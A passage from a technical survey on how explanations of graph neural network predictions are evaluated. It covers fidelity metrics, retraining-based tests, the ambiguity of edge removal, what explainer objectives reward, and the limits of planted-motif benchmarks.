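The tests also included deliberately bad explanations. On graphs made from images of handwritten digits, reversing the ground-truth importance of every edge gave the best faithfulness score. On BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset of random graphs that each contain a planted house-shaped subgraph or five-node cycle, random explanations scored highest.

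Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, construct an example that can be worked out by hand. Each graph has 100 nodes, and each pair of nodes has an even chance of being joined by an edge, which gives about 2,500 edges in a typical graph. At least half of the graphs also contain one particular cycle through all 100 nodes. The label is 1 if the graph contains the cycle and has at least 1,250 edges. Virtually every graph has that many edges, so in practice the cycle alone decides the label. If a classifier follows this rule exactly, the natural explanation for an output of 1 is the cycle. But the cycle on its own has only 100 edges, so the classifier outputs 0 for it, and the cycle gets the worst possible Fid−. On the difference Fid+ − Fid−, a random half of the graph's edges scores at least as well as the cycle.

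Zheng and colleagues regard this as a failure of the score. One can reply that the classifier does depend on the number of edges, and that keeping only the cycle exposed this dependence. Which view is right depends on the graphs the explanation is meant to cover. The edge count makes no difference if the classifier will only receive typical graphs, but a developer needs to know about the dependence if small or damaged graphs may arrive after deployment.

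Comparing an explainer's deletions with random ones partly controls for the strangeness of a damaged graph, because random deletions damage the graph too. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, delete edges one at a time in the order of an explainer's ranking, until the prediction changes or 100 edges are gone. They then count how often the output is lower than after the same number of random deletions. In a benchmark of eight explainers and about two million explanations, several widely used methods did poorly on this test. The comparison doesn't remove the whole effect of strangeness, because deletions concentrated in one place can cut a graph in two where scattered ones would not.

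### Retraining, partial removal and fine-tuning

GInX-Eval deals with distribution shift by training the GNN further on graphs with edges removed. Amara and colleagues first remove the 10% of edges that a given explainer ranks highest from every graph in the training and test sets. They continue training the GNN on the reduced training graphs, measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs, and repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on. The GInX score at each level is 1 minus the test accuracy, so a high score means that the model cannot classify accurately without the removed edges.

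The procedure was tested on synthetic graphs with planted houses or grids. Without further training, accuracy fell even when the irrelevant edges were removed first. With further training, removing irrelevant edges did not lower accuracy, while removing the planted motifs lowered it sharply. Among real explainers, Integrated Gradients, PGExplainer and several others did no better than a random choice of edges. GNNExplainer did better than the gradient methods, whereas the ordinary faithfulness score ranks them the other way around.

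A score from a retrained model can be a poor description of the original model, as the three-node example from the previous section shows. In that example, $a$ is the label plus noise, $b$ is the noise, $c$ is the label itself, and the original model computes $a - b$. To remove a node, we set its number to zero in every graph.

| Nodes removed | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy after retraining |
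|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 50% | 100% |
| $a$ and $c$ | 50% | 50% |
| $b$ and $c$ | 84% | 84% |

An explainer that correctly reports that the original model uses $a$ and $b$ gets a GInX score of 0, the lowest possible, because the retrained model uses $c$ instead. An explainer that reports $a$ and $c$, the two features that separate the classes, gets the highest score. GInX-Eval therefore measures how much information about the true label is missing from the rest of the graph.

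A high score is evidence that an accurate original model used some of what was removed, because if retraining cannot restore the accuracy, the rest of the graph probably does not contain enough information. A low score is not evidence about what the original model used, since the same information may exist elsewhere in the graph. The poor scores of the gradient methods therefore don't show that those methods misdescribe the models. On every dataset but one, the test also barely distinguished the ground-truth edges from random ones, since removing either reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

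Lighter retraining raises the same question. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that poor fidelity scores improved once the classifier had been briefly adapted, and attributes the initial poor scores to distribution shift. That is plausible, but the adapted classifier may also have learned to use features it ignored before.

Robust Fidelity, proposed by Zheng and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and removes fewer edges from the graph. To measure necessity, it deletes a random 10% of the explanation's edges instead of all of them. To measure sufficiency, it keeps the explanation and a random 90% of the other edges. It repeats each step, 50 times in their experiments, and averages the change in output.

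To test the robust version of Fid+, Zheng and colleagues gradually corrupted the known motifs in four datasets by dropping some of their edges and adding irrelevant ones. A good necessity score should fall steadily as an explanation moves away from the motif, which would give a rank correlation of −1. For a GCN, the correlations were 0.23, 0.10, −0.92 and −0.19 with ordinary Fid+, and all −0.99 or −1 with the robust version. For a GIN, the robust version did equally well on three datasets but ranked the explanations in exactly the reverse order on the fourth. The result also depends on the share of edges deleted, and on one dataset the correlation was positive once that share exceeded 20%.

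One molecule from the mutagenicity data shows how the scores differ. Zheng and colleagues compared its accepted explanation, the chemical group known to matter, with an adversarial subgraph ten edits away.

| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid+ | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.092 | 0.303 |
| Adversarial | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.056 | 0.352 |

The adversarial subgraph does better on both ordinary scores, and the accepted one does better on the robust scores. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the robust scores are right. This conclusion assumes that the GCN uses the group that chemists would choose, but the GCN classified only 81% of the test molecules correctly and may have relied on other parts of the molecule. Agreement with a known motif shows that an explanation is plausible, but it validates a measure of faithfulness only if the model uses the motif.

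Robust Fidelity also changes what is measured to the original model's sensitivity to small deletions, which can be low even for a part whose full removal greatly lowers the output. Suppose a model's output falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when at least one of a nitro group's two bonds is missing. If each bond independently has a 10% chance of deletion, this happens 19% of the time, and the average fall is 0.13. In a second model, the output falls by the same amount, but only when both bonds are missing. This happens 1% of the time, and the average fall is 0.007. Deleting the whole group lowers the output by 0.7 in both models.

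**F-Fidelity** (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines partial removal with training. The paper points out that when a model is retrained on graphs without the parts an explainer chose, the pattern of the gaps can reveal the class. If an explainer always removes a house from one class and a grid from the other, the retrained model can learn to recognise the gaps. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts removed. This step uses no explainer, so the same copy can be used to evaluate all of them. When they evaluate an explanation, they never remove a larger share of the input than the largest share removed during fine-tuning.

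The main experiments used images, time series and text. Each experiment mixed increasing amounts of noise into a standard explanation and checked whether each score ranked the results from least to most noisy. For one explainer on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, the correlation should have been −1. It was 0.81 for ordinary Fid+, 0.20 for Robust Fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. On text, ordinary fidelity already worked almost perfectly, because the models coped well with missing words. The size of the problem therefore depends on the model, and one can estimate it by removing random parts of the input and checking how quickly accuracy falls.

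The fine-tuned copy is still a different model from the original. In the three-node example, a copy trained with random nodes missing would learn to use $c$, which gives the label whenever it is present. F-Fidelity could then rate $c$ as important, although the original model ignores it. Comparing the two models' predictions on intact graphs would not reveal this difference, because both predict the correct label every time.

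### Two ways to remove an edge

"Removing an edge" is ambiguous even when the model and the amount of removal are fixed. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, by Rocco Mattia Di Mauro, Marco Grassia and Giuseppe Mangioni, distinguishes two interventions. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the set of edges, such as node degrees and attention weights. Message suppression sets the edge's message to zero but leaves those quantities unchanged.

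In the first round of a GCN on the four-node graph, B receives about 1.1 in total, none of it from C, whose message is zero. Suppressing that message therefore changes nothing. Deleting the edge B–C does change B's total, even though the edge carries no information from C, because the deletion reduces B's degree from 3 to 2, counting its connection to itself. The weight of B's own message rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and that of A's message from $1/\sqrt{6}$ to 1/2, so the total becomes 1.5.

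The two interventions can push the output in opposite directions. Di Mauro and colleagues give the example of a node that averages three messages, each with a weight of 1/3. If two of the edges are removed, the remaining message has a weight of 1 under structural deletion and 1/3 under message suppression. Suppose the messages are 2, 4 and 9, with an average of 5, and only the 9 is kept. Structural deletion raises the result to 9, and message suppression lowers it to 3.

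Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two interventions always give the same output if every layer meets two conditions and the readout uses only the final node vectors. Adding a zero message must not change the result of combining a node's messages, and the weights of the remaining messages must not depend on which edges exist. The proof goes layer by layer. If the node vectors agree before a layer, both interventions pass the same messages with the same weights, so the vectors also agree after it. GIN with plain sums meets both conditions. GCN and GATv2 violate the condition on weights, because deleting an edge changes the node degrees used by GCN and the attention weights used by GATv2. Plain averaging violates the condition on zero messages, because a zero message still counts in the denominator.

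For layers that add up their messages, the first-layer difference between the interventions at node $v$ is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{\text{surviving } u \to v} \big(c_{uv}^{\text{new}} - c_{uv}^{\text{old}}\big)\,\psi_u,$$

where $\psi_u$ is the message from $u$ and $c_{uv}$ its weight. The removed edges do not appear in the formula. The whole difference comes from the changed weights of the edges that remain.

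### Explainers and evaluators can use different interventions

An explainer also removes or weakens edges while it computes its scores, so it may use a different intervention from the person who evaluates it. To find out how much this matters, Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of Integrated Gradients for edges. Both multiply every edge by a gate that moves from 0 to 1. The structural version applies the gate before the model computes degrees or attention, while the message version applies it to the message afterwards.

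This gives two rankings of the edges for every prediction. The researchers evaluated both under each intervention, removing up to half of the edges in steps of 10%. At each step they recorded the fall in the logit, the model's raw score for the class it originally predicted. A ranking's fidelity is the area under the resulting curve. They used nine datasets and trained 40 models for each combination of dataset and architecture, with two to five layers and ten random starts per depth.

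In the nine GIN combinations, which served as a control, the two interventions agreed on the logit to within 0.00001, as expected from the theory. Eight GCN and three GATv2 combinations remained after the exclusion of models that had learned too little. In 10 of these 11, which ranking had the higher fidelity depended on the intervention used for evaluation. In nine, each ranking had the higher fidelity under its own intervention. The table shows three of those nine and the two exceptions.

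| Dataset and model | Lead of the structural ranking under structural deletion | Lead of the message ranking under message suppression |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |

On Synth-Dist, where the label depends on the distance between two planted houses, the message ranking did better under both interventions, but by a much larger margin under its own. On BA-2Motifs the overall result was unclear, and which ranking did better depended on the depth of the network.

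A ranking can be expected to do best under the intervention that produced it, so someone comparing the two rankings on a GCN could usually make either one score higher by choosing how to delete edges, without changing the model, the data or the rankings.

The results also depend on which output is measured and how edges are removed. Measuring the model's margin between classes instead of the logit reduced the number of matching wins from nine to eight. An undirected edge consists of two arcs, one in each direction, and the main experiment ranked and removed them separately. When both arcs were treated as a single bond, each ranking won under its own intervention in all 11 combinations.

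The results for GNNExplainer were weaker. Its mask can also be applied before or after the model computes degrees and attention, and a widely used implementation applies it afterwards. Each version did better than the other under its own intervention in only four of the 11 combinations. In seven combinations, a single fixed ranking from the standard version received different fidelity scores under the two interventions. But GNNExplainer often returned quite different rankings when run again on the same graph, and even 1,600 optimization steps did not reliably make the rankings stable. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore call this part of their study exploratory.

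They do not call either intervention correct. Structural deletion suits questions about what the model would do if a connection did not exist, while message suppression suits questions about what the message itself contributes. Both can cause distribution shift, because deletion can produce chemically impossible molecules and suppression can put the network into internal states that it never reached in training.

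### What a causal statement about an edge must specify

"This edge caused the prediction" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the trained model, the input graph, the exact intervention, and the output that changed. An example is "In this GCN, deleting both arcs of this bond from this molecule and recomputing the degrees lowers the logit for the class 'mutagenic' by 0.8." If the number comes from a retrained or fine-tuned copy of the model, the claim is about that copy.

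Fidelity scores average such effects over many graphs and usually over many edges at once, so a high Fid+ for a subgraph does not show that any particular edge in it matters. The scores are also not probabilities of causation. *RACE* (2026), a method that searches for small sets of connections whose deletion changes a prediction, reports necessity and sufficiency but explicitly does not present their product as a causal probability.

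The statement must also say which other parts of the graph stay in place. For the model that needs a nitro group or a ring, deleting either one from a molecule that has both leaves the output at 0.9, but deleting both lowers it to 0.2.

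## What the explainers' objectives reward

Each explainer optimises or averages some quantity, and that quantity determines what it marks. Some researchers suspect that the common choices pick out parts that merely go along with the predicted class. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, call existing methods "prone to give spurious correlations as explanations". Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

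1. An explainer searches for a small subgraph with high mutual information with the prediction, which means that knowing the subgraph removes much of the uncertainty about the prediction.
2. If the model is accurate, its predictions nearly match the true classes, so any class-separating feature has high mutual information with the prediction.
3. A class-separating feature need not affect the model's output. Node $c$ in the three-node example reveals the class perfectly, and the model ignores it.
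4. Therefore the explainer may return class-separating features that are not causes of the prediction.

The conclusion follows if explainers really maximise mutual information across a dataset. Most of them do something else.

### GNNExplainer's objective

Ying and colleagues define the best explanation subgraph $G_S$ as the one that maximises

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S),$$

subject to a limit on its size. (The full formula also selects node features.) $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The model is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and only the second term matters. To compute it, one gives $G_S$ to the trained model and measures how uncertain the output is. But a two-class model that is 99% sure of one class is exactly as certain as a model that is 99% sure of the other, so low entropy does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

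In practice, GNNExplainer minimises a different quantity, the cross-entropy between the predicted class $\hat y$ and the model's output on the masked graph:

$$\min_M \; -\log P_\Phi\big(\hat y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the trained model, $A$ is the adjacency matrix, and $\sigma(M)$ is the mask that multiplies the entries of $A$. The loss is small when the model still gives $\hat y$ a high probability after masking. Other terms penalise large masks and push the mask's values towards 0 or 1.

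*Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Shirani and Luo, 2024) analyzes a common information-based objective that rewards a subgraph for predicting the label while containing as little other information about the graph as possible. The paper proves that whenever the graph determines the label, some explainer achieves the best possible value with explanations that signal the class and contain no other information about the graph. Such an explainer could, for instance, return one arbitrary pair of edges for every mutagenic molecule and a different pair for every other molecule. Anyone who knew which pair stood for which class could identify the class, but would learn nothing about how the model reached it.

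Cross-entropy avoids this problem because the trained model itself has to predict the class from the subgraph. Ying and colleagues adopted it partly because it was efficient to compute. Huang and colleagues point out that it also removes a flaw in the original objective.

### From preserving a prediction to explaining it

Even with cross-entropy, a subgraph that preserves the predicted class is not necessarily one the model relied on. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (2024) states the usual assumption that a subgraph with high mutual information is the relevant region and that "the rest can be discarded without affecting" the prediction. But the rest may still have played a part even if discarding it leaves the prediction unchanged, as with the model that needs a nitro group or a ring.

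The reasons researchers give for the objective also differ from what it measures. Luo and colleagues justify it by saying that an edge is important if removing it dramatically changes the prediction. Removing an edge tests whether it is necessary, but the objective keeps the subgraph and removes everything else. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) therefore describes the mutual-information objective as capturing sufficiency.

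### How PGExplainer and SubgraphX differ

PGExplainer starts from the same mutual-information formula as GNNExplainer but uses a slightly different loss. GNNExplainer's loss rewards a high probability for the predicted class, while PGExplainer's rewards a masked graph that reproduces the model's original probabilities. If the model originally gave the predicted class a probability of 73%, a subgraph that raises it to 95% improves GNNExplainer's loss but worsens PGExplainer's.

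PGExplainer's scoring network also has limited input, because the GNN's vectors for an edge's two end nodes contain information only from nearby nodes. Huang and colleagues show that this is a handicap when any of several motifs can produce the label. The best small explanation would mark only one motif, but the score of an edge in one motif cannot depend on whether another motif exists far away in the graph. Marking every motif may still be more useful to someone looking for causes of the prediction.

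SubgraphX scores a subgraph by its Shapley value, which includes the subgraph's interactions with the rest of the graph. Yuan and colleagues considered scoring each candidate by the model's output on it alone, which would test whether it suffices, but rejected this because it misses those interactions. To compute the Shapley value, SubgraphX sets the features of left-out nodes to zero but keeps their edges.

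The three nitro-group models from the previous section each output 0.9 if their condition holds and 0.2 otherwise. If we treat the ring as a single player, the Shapley value of the nitro group is 0.7 when the nitro group alone decides the output, and 0.35 both when both parts are required and when either is enough. SubgraphX therefore gives a positive score to a part that works only in combination, but the score does not distinguish a necessary part from a replaceable one.

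On 50 molecules from the BBBP dataset, removing SubgraphX's explanations lowered the model's output by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule and GNNExplainer took 16. The test somewhat favours SubgraphX, because SubgraphX scores a subgraph by averaging several comparisons of the model's output with and without it, and one of these resembles removing the subgraph from an otherwise intact graph.

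### A test on three nodes

In the three-node example, $a$ is the label $y$ plus noise $d$, $b$ is $d$, $c$ is $y$, and the model predicts the sign of $a - b$. Suppose an explainer may keep only one node and sets the others to zero. The table gives the output for three graphs with $y = 1$.

| Noise $d$ | All nodes | Only $a$ | Only $b$ | Only $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
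| −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When $d = 0.5$, only node $a$ preserves the prediction. When $d = -1.5$, only $b$ does, although $b$ is unrelated to the class. When $d = -0.5$, either node preserves it, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Across the dataset, $a$ is the only sufficient node in 50% of graphs, $b$ is the only one in 16%, and either is sufficient in the remaining 34%.

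Both $a$ and $b$ cause the prediction in every graph, so a one-node explanation always omits at least one cause. Node $c$ separates the classes best but is never sufficient for the prediction. The objective therefore returns a sufficient part of the graph, which may omit a cause of the prediction and need not separate the classes.

The explainers could still omit a node if they were not limited to one. Suppose the usual logistic function turns the model's output into a probability. At $d = 0.5$, the predicted class has a probability of 73% with both $a$ and $b$, and 82% with $a$ alone, because $b$ counts against the prediction in this graph. GNNExplainer's loss is therefore lower without $b$, even with no penalty on large explanations. At $d = -1.5$, its loss is lower without $a$ for the same reason. PGExplainer's loss is lowest with both nodes, because they reproduce the original 73%. But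 leaving out $b$ at $d = 0.5$ raises that loss by only 0.02, so a small penalty on size is enough to exclude $b$.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, and Ying and colleagues noticed that hiding a feature already close to zero has little effect, even if the model depends on it. GNNExplainer therefore replaces hidden node features with values drawn from the data. This does not change the result much here. At $d = -1.5$, keeping $b$ and drawing the other values at random preserves the prediction 84% of the time, compared with 31% for keeping $a$. At $d = -0.5$, where replacement with zero gave a tie, random values favour $a$ only slightly, by 69% to 62%.

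### Several subgraphs for one prediction

Zhao and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a real dataset of film reviews, in which each word is a node and edges join grammatically related words. One review, labeled positive, says a film "isn't going to win any academy awards" but will "definitely win some hearts". GNNExplainer marked "definitely win some hearts" in one run and "win academy awards" in another.

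Zhao and colleagues explain such cases with a causal diagram of the model's computation, in which the model extracts patterns from the graph and these patterns produce the prediction. The distribution of graphs also influences both what a graph looks like and how the model responds to it. A subgraph can therefore preserve a prediction for two reasons unrelated to the original computation. It may be so unlike the training graphs that the model's output is unreliable, or the model may extract different patterns from it that happen to lead to the same class.

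The review fits the second account. Outside its sentence, "win academy awards" sounds like praise, but in the review it is part of a concession. The two runs alone don't prove that this phrase played no part in the original prediction, because both phrases could have contributed, as $a$ and $b$ do when $d = -0.5$. Deleting each phrase from the full sentence would help to show whether both did.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to require the subgraph to resemble the original graph inside the model as well as in the final prediction. They add a second term to the loss:

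$$\min_{G'} \; H_C\big(\hat Y, f(G')\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{align}}(G, G')$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, and the second compares the model's internal vectors for the two graphs at every layer. The simplest version of the second term measures the distance between the vectors. A more elaborate version groups the vectors of many graphs into about 20 clusters, then compares the two graphs' positions relative to the cluster centres. The reasoning is that if two graphs have similar vectors at one layer, the later layers will process them similarly.

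To measure consistency, they ran each explainer five times, took the six top-ranked edges from each run, and counted how many edges differed between runs. The table shows the average differences with and without a version of alignment that represents the clusters as normal distributions. Tree-Grid is a synthetic dataset in which small grids are attached to a tree.

| Explainer | Tree-Grid, original | Tree-Grid, aligned | Mutagenicity, original | Mutagenicity, aligned |
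|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 4.39 | 2.13 | 4.78 | 3.85 |
| PGExplainer | 1.38 | 0.13 | 3.42 | 1.15 |

Alignment made both explainers more consistent, but an explainer that always marked $c$ would be perfectly consistent and always wrong about the model. Alignment can also favour this mistake. Suppose a GNN copies $c$ into its internal vectors but its last layer gives $c$ a weight of zero. Removing $c$ changes the vectors but not the prediction, so the alignment term rewards the explainer for keeping $c$, a class-separating feature that the model does not use. In the same example, the term also correctly rewards keeping both $a$ and $b$.

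### Two other kinds of instability

In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) tested GNNExplainer on a problem with a well-understood answer. They trained GCN, GATv2 and GIN models to distinguish two kinds of 300-node random graph. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, edges connect nodes at random. In Barabási–Albert graphs, new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many connections, which creates a few large hubs. Each node had four features: its degree, its neighbours' average degree, how densely its neighbours are connected to one another, and its core number, which measures how deeply it sits in a well-connected part of the graph.

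Every model reached 100% accuracy. The researchers expected degree to be the most important feature because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degrees. But GNNExplainer often rated neighbour degree or core number at least as highly as degree. The ratings also changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the vectors and the random seed. Only the density of connections among neighbours had a consistently low rating. The ratings varied similarly when the task was to distinguish randomly rewired versions of four real networks, including the internet and US airports.

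These results do not show how much of the variation comes from GNNExplainer, because each new seed produces a new trained model, which may reach the same accuracy by using different features. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that either the model or the explainer could be responsible. The disagreement with theory is also weak evidence about the explainer, since the theory describes how the classes differ, not which features a particular GNN uses. The experiment does show that one model's explanation is a poor basis for general conclusions about the data. Testing the explainer requires rerunning it on a fixed model, as Zhao and colleagues did.

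Self-explaining GNNs can give inconsistent explanations even without randomness. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* reports that when such a model receives its own explanation as input, it may drop edges that it selected the first time or add new ones. In four models trained on BA-2Motifs, the edges that changed were mostly outside the planted motifs. The model scores an edge from the vectors of its end nodes, which depend on messages from their neighbours, so weakening the surrounding edges changes the score.

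The proposed repair runs the model twice and lowers the score of any edge whose score changed. This improved agreement with the ground-truth edges in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points. But agreement with ground truth measures plausibility, and a stable score does not show that the edge causes the prediction. A model could give an edge a high score every time because of the edge's own features, even if the prediction would be the same without that edge.

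### Class separation as a merit

Some researchers treat class separation as a sign of a good explanation. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *GOAt*, introduce a "discriminability" score. They feed each explanation subgraph to the GNN, record the vector $h_S$ just before the final classifier, and average these vectors within each class. The score is the distance between the two averages:

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i \in \text{class } 1} h_{S_i} - \frac{1}{N_2}\sum_{j \in \text{class } 2} h_{S_j} \Big\rVert_2$$

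Lu and colleagues compared explanations only for graphs that the model classifies correctly. On BA-2Motifs, with explanations containing about 30% of the edges, GNNExplainer's explanations for the two classes formed a single cluster, while those of GOAt, the explainer that Lu and colleagues propose, separated completely. They conclude that GOAt is better at producing accurate, class-specific explanations.

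An explanation can score highly without containing the causes of the prediction. Suppose the vector before the classifier in the three-node example holds $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the classifier gives them weights of 1, −1 and 0. An explainer that always marks the two causes of the prediction, $a$ and $b$, scores 2, and so does one that marks only the unused node $c$. One that marks $a$ and $c$, the two class-separating features, scores 2.83, the highest score for any pair.

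A faithful explanation can also score low. Lu and colleagues note that a model can classify BA-2Motifs perfectly by recognising the house and assigning every other graph to the other class. The five-node cycle then plays no special role in the prediction, so a faithful explanation of a graph with a cycle need not mark it.

GOAt's own scores depend much more directly on the model. It writes the GNN's output as a sum of products and divides each product equally among the variables in it. If one term is $10 \times A_{11} \times A_{12} \times A_{23}$ and all three edges are present, each edge receives 10/3. The method uses no training or randomness, so repeated runs give identical scores. GOAt thus describes the model's computation, but the discriminability test used to evaluate it also rewards features that the computation ignores.

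### How far the original argument holds

GNNExplainer masks parts of the trained model's input and measures how the output changes. The main weakness of the original argument is that it assumes explainers look for statistical associations in a dataset. If the output never depends on a part of the graph, changing that part's mask cannot reduce the cross-entropy, and the size penalty pushes the mask towards zero, so GNNExplainer does not select the part merely because it separates the classes. Ying and colleagues likewise note that GNNExplainer does not select disconnected edges, because they cannot influence the prediction.

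This reply has limits even for GNNExplainer. A model may ignore a feature in complete graphs but use it in damaged ones. If a GNN computed $a - b$ whenever either number was nonzero and used $c$ only when both were zero, $c$ alone would preserve every prediction, and GNNExplainer could return it. The optimisation may also stop before the masks of irrelevant edges have reached zero. If the user asks for ten edges when only six matter, the explanation will include four irrelevant edges.

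The reply applies to how PGExplainer trains its scoring network, but less directly to the scores the network produces. During training, the objective doesn't reward keeping an edge that the GNN ignores. After training, the network scores new edges from their vectors, without testing whether those edges affect the GNN's prediction. An ignored edge can therefore get a high score if its vectors resemble those of edges that mattered in other graphs.

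SubgraphX is better protected against crediting nodes the model ignores, because Shapley values satisfy the dummy axiom, which gives a score of zero to any player that never changes the output. But SubgraphX treats a candidate subgraph as one player, so it can still include an ignored node alongside nodes that matter. The averages used to compute Shapley values also include many graphs with most of their features set to zero, and the model may behave unusually on these graphs.

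Gradients and Integrated Gradients give exactly zero to an input that the model ignores, but GOAt may not. It is hard to determine how much each input contributed to switching a unit on or off, so GOAt divides that credit equally among all edges within reach. An edge that had no influence on the unit can therefore receive a share because of its position, not because it separates the classes.

Whether a surrogate method finds causes depends on the data used to fit its simpler model. If the surrogate is fitted to naturally occurring graphs, it may assign importance to a feature that the network doesn't use but that is correlated with one it does. Fitting the surrogate to graphs whose features were changed independently of one another largely avoids this.

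The reply is weakest for self-explaining models, which have no fixed model to test the selected subgraph against. The selector and the predictor are trained together, so the selector can learn to encode the class in its choice of edges, and the predictor can learn to decode it.

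## Checking explanations against planted motifs and known biology

To check whether an explainer marks what its objective is designed to find, researchers usually run it on graphs for which they believe they know the right answer. In synthetic graphs, the answer is a motif they planted, and in medical data, it is a list of genes already linked to a disease.

### The planted-motif test

Ying and colleagues introduced the standard test together with GNNExplainer. A researcher generates graphs in which a motif determines the label, trains a GNN on them, and measures how much of the motif the explainer finds. The best-known dataset, BA-Shapes, consists of a random graph of 300 nodes, 80 five-node houses attached to it, and some extra random edges. The GNN classifies each node as the top of a house, a shoulder, a bottom corner or none of these. For any node in a house, the six edges of that house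 count as the correct explanation. Tree-Cycles works the same way, with six-node cycles attached to a tree.

A high score shows that the explainer found a cause of the label, because the labelling rule refers to the motif. It shows that the explainer found the cause of the prediction only if the model uses the whole motif and nothing else. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark of GNN explainers, acknowledges that it is "not always clear" whether a model used the ground truth. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), which trained image classifiers on known targets to test an explanation method, warns that such a classifier has "a known training target, not a known mechanism". The same is true of a GNN trained on planted house motifs. Its accuracy limits what it can output, but many different computations give the same outputs.

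### How an accurate model can do without the motif

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes several ways in which the premise fails. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), a review of explanation methods for images, text and graphs, summarises them.

A model may predict one class by default, as Lu and colleagues noted for the houses and cycles of BA-2Motifs. Suppose the two motifs are equally common and the model computes $4h - 2$, where $h$ is 1 if there is a house and 0 otherwise. It predicts "house" when the result is positive and "cycle" otherwise. A graph with a cycle gets −2, and deleting the cycle doesn't change that, so a faithful explainer gives every edge in the graph the same score. The usual measure is the ROC AUC, the probability that a random motif edge scores higher than a random edge outside the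 motif, with ties counted as half. The faithful explainer gets at most 1 on the house graphs and 0.5 on the cycle graphs, an average of at most 0.75, while an explainer that wrongly marks the cycle can get 1 on both.

A model may also need only part of a motif. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge between the two nodes where the roof meets the walls. A model can therefore tell the two motifs apart by detecting that edge alone, for example through the third connection it gives each of those nodes. An explainer that correctly marks only this edge finds just one of the six edges in the accepted explanation.

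Some benchmarks are so easy that a method can pass without using the model. In BA-Shapes, the node to be explained is part of the house motif, and every other node in the house is at most two steps away, so marking the nearest edges recovers most of the motif. Personalised PageRank also favours nearby nodes. It scores each node by how often it would be visited by a walker who follows random edges and often jumps back to the starting node. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) found that simple baselines of this kind almost always beat purpose-built explainers on the original synthetic datasets.

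Comparing explanations with a planted motif is meaningless if the model is weak. A GNN that is right only 60% of the time on two equally common classes cannot be following the planted rule, so an explainer that misses the motif may be describing the model correctly.

Finally, the architecture may force an accurate model to use more than the motif. In a GCN, the edge that attaches a house to the rest of the graph gives one of the house's nodes an extra neighbor, which reduces the weights of the messages that node receives from inside the house. Deleting that edge can change the output, so it is a cause of the prediction, but the benchmark counts selecting it as a mistake.

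### When a triangle is enough

Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, checked the premise on BA-Shapes. They fed a trained three-layer GCN different parts of the graph around a node and measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of its output.

| Part given to the model | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
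| Everything within reach of the node | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| The node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The house gave the most confident prediction for bottom nodes. For shoulder nodes, the full surroundings did slightly better, and for top nodes, the house was hardly better than the node alone. Himmelhuber and colleagues also tried smaller shapes for the left shoulder. The square and the triangle led to the correct class in nearly all cases, as the house did, and with similarly low entropy.

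So either shape is enough for the prediction, but the model may still use both when it receives the whole house. Finding out would require deleting edges from the intact house. Himmelhuber and colleagues propose trying candidate motifs on each trained GNN and adopting the best as the ground truth. This is an improvement because it ties the ground truth to the model. But the search picks whichever motif keeps the prediction correct and confident, much as GNNExplainer's objective does, so the new benchmark would favour explainers of that type.

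They also found that ROC AUC overstates an explainer's accuracy when the motif is a small part of the graph. Suppose a graph has 106 edges, six of them in the motif, and the explainer ranks six wrong edges first and the six motif edges next. Each motif edge still ranks above 94 of the 100 other edges, so the ROC AUC is 0.94, although a user who looks at the top six edges sees no part of the motif. The area under the precision-recall curve depends on how many of the top-ranked edges are right, and in this example it is about 0.35. On shoulder nodes, GNNExplainer scored 0.98 by ROC AUC and 0.51 by area under the precision-recall curve.

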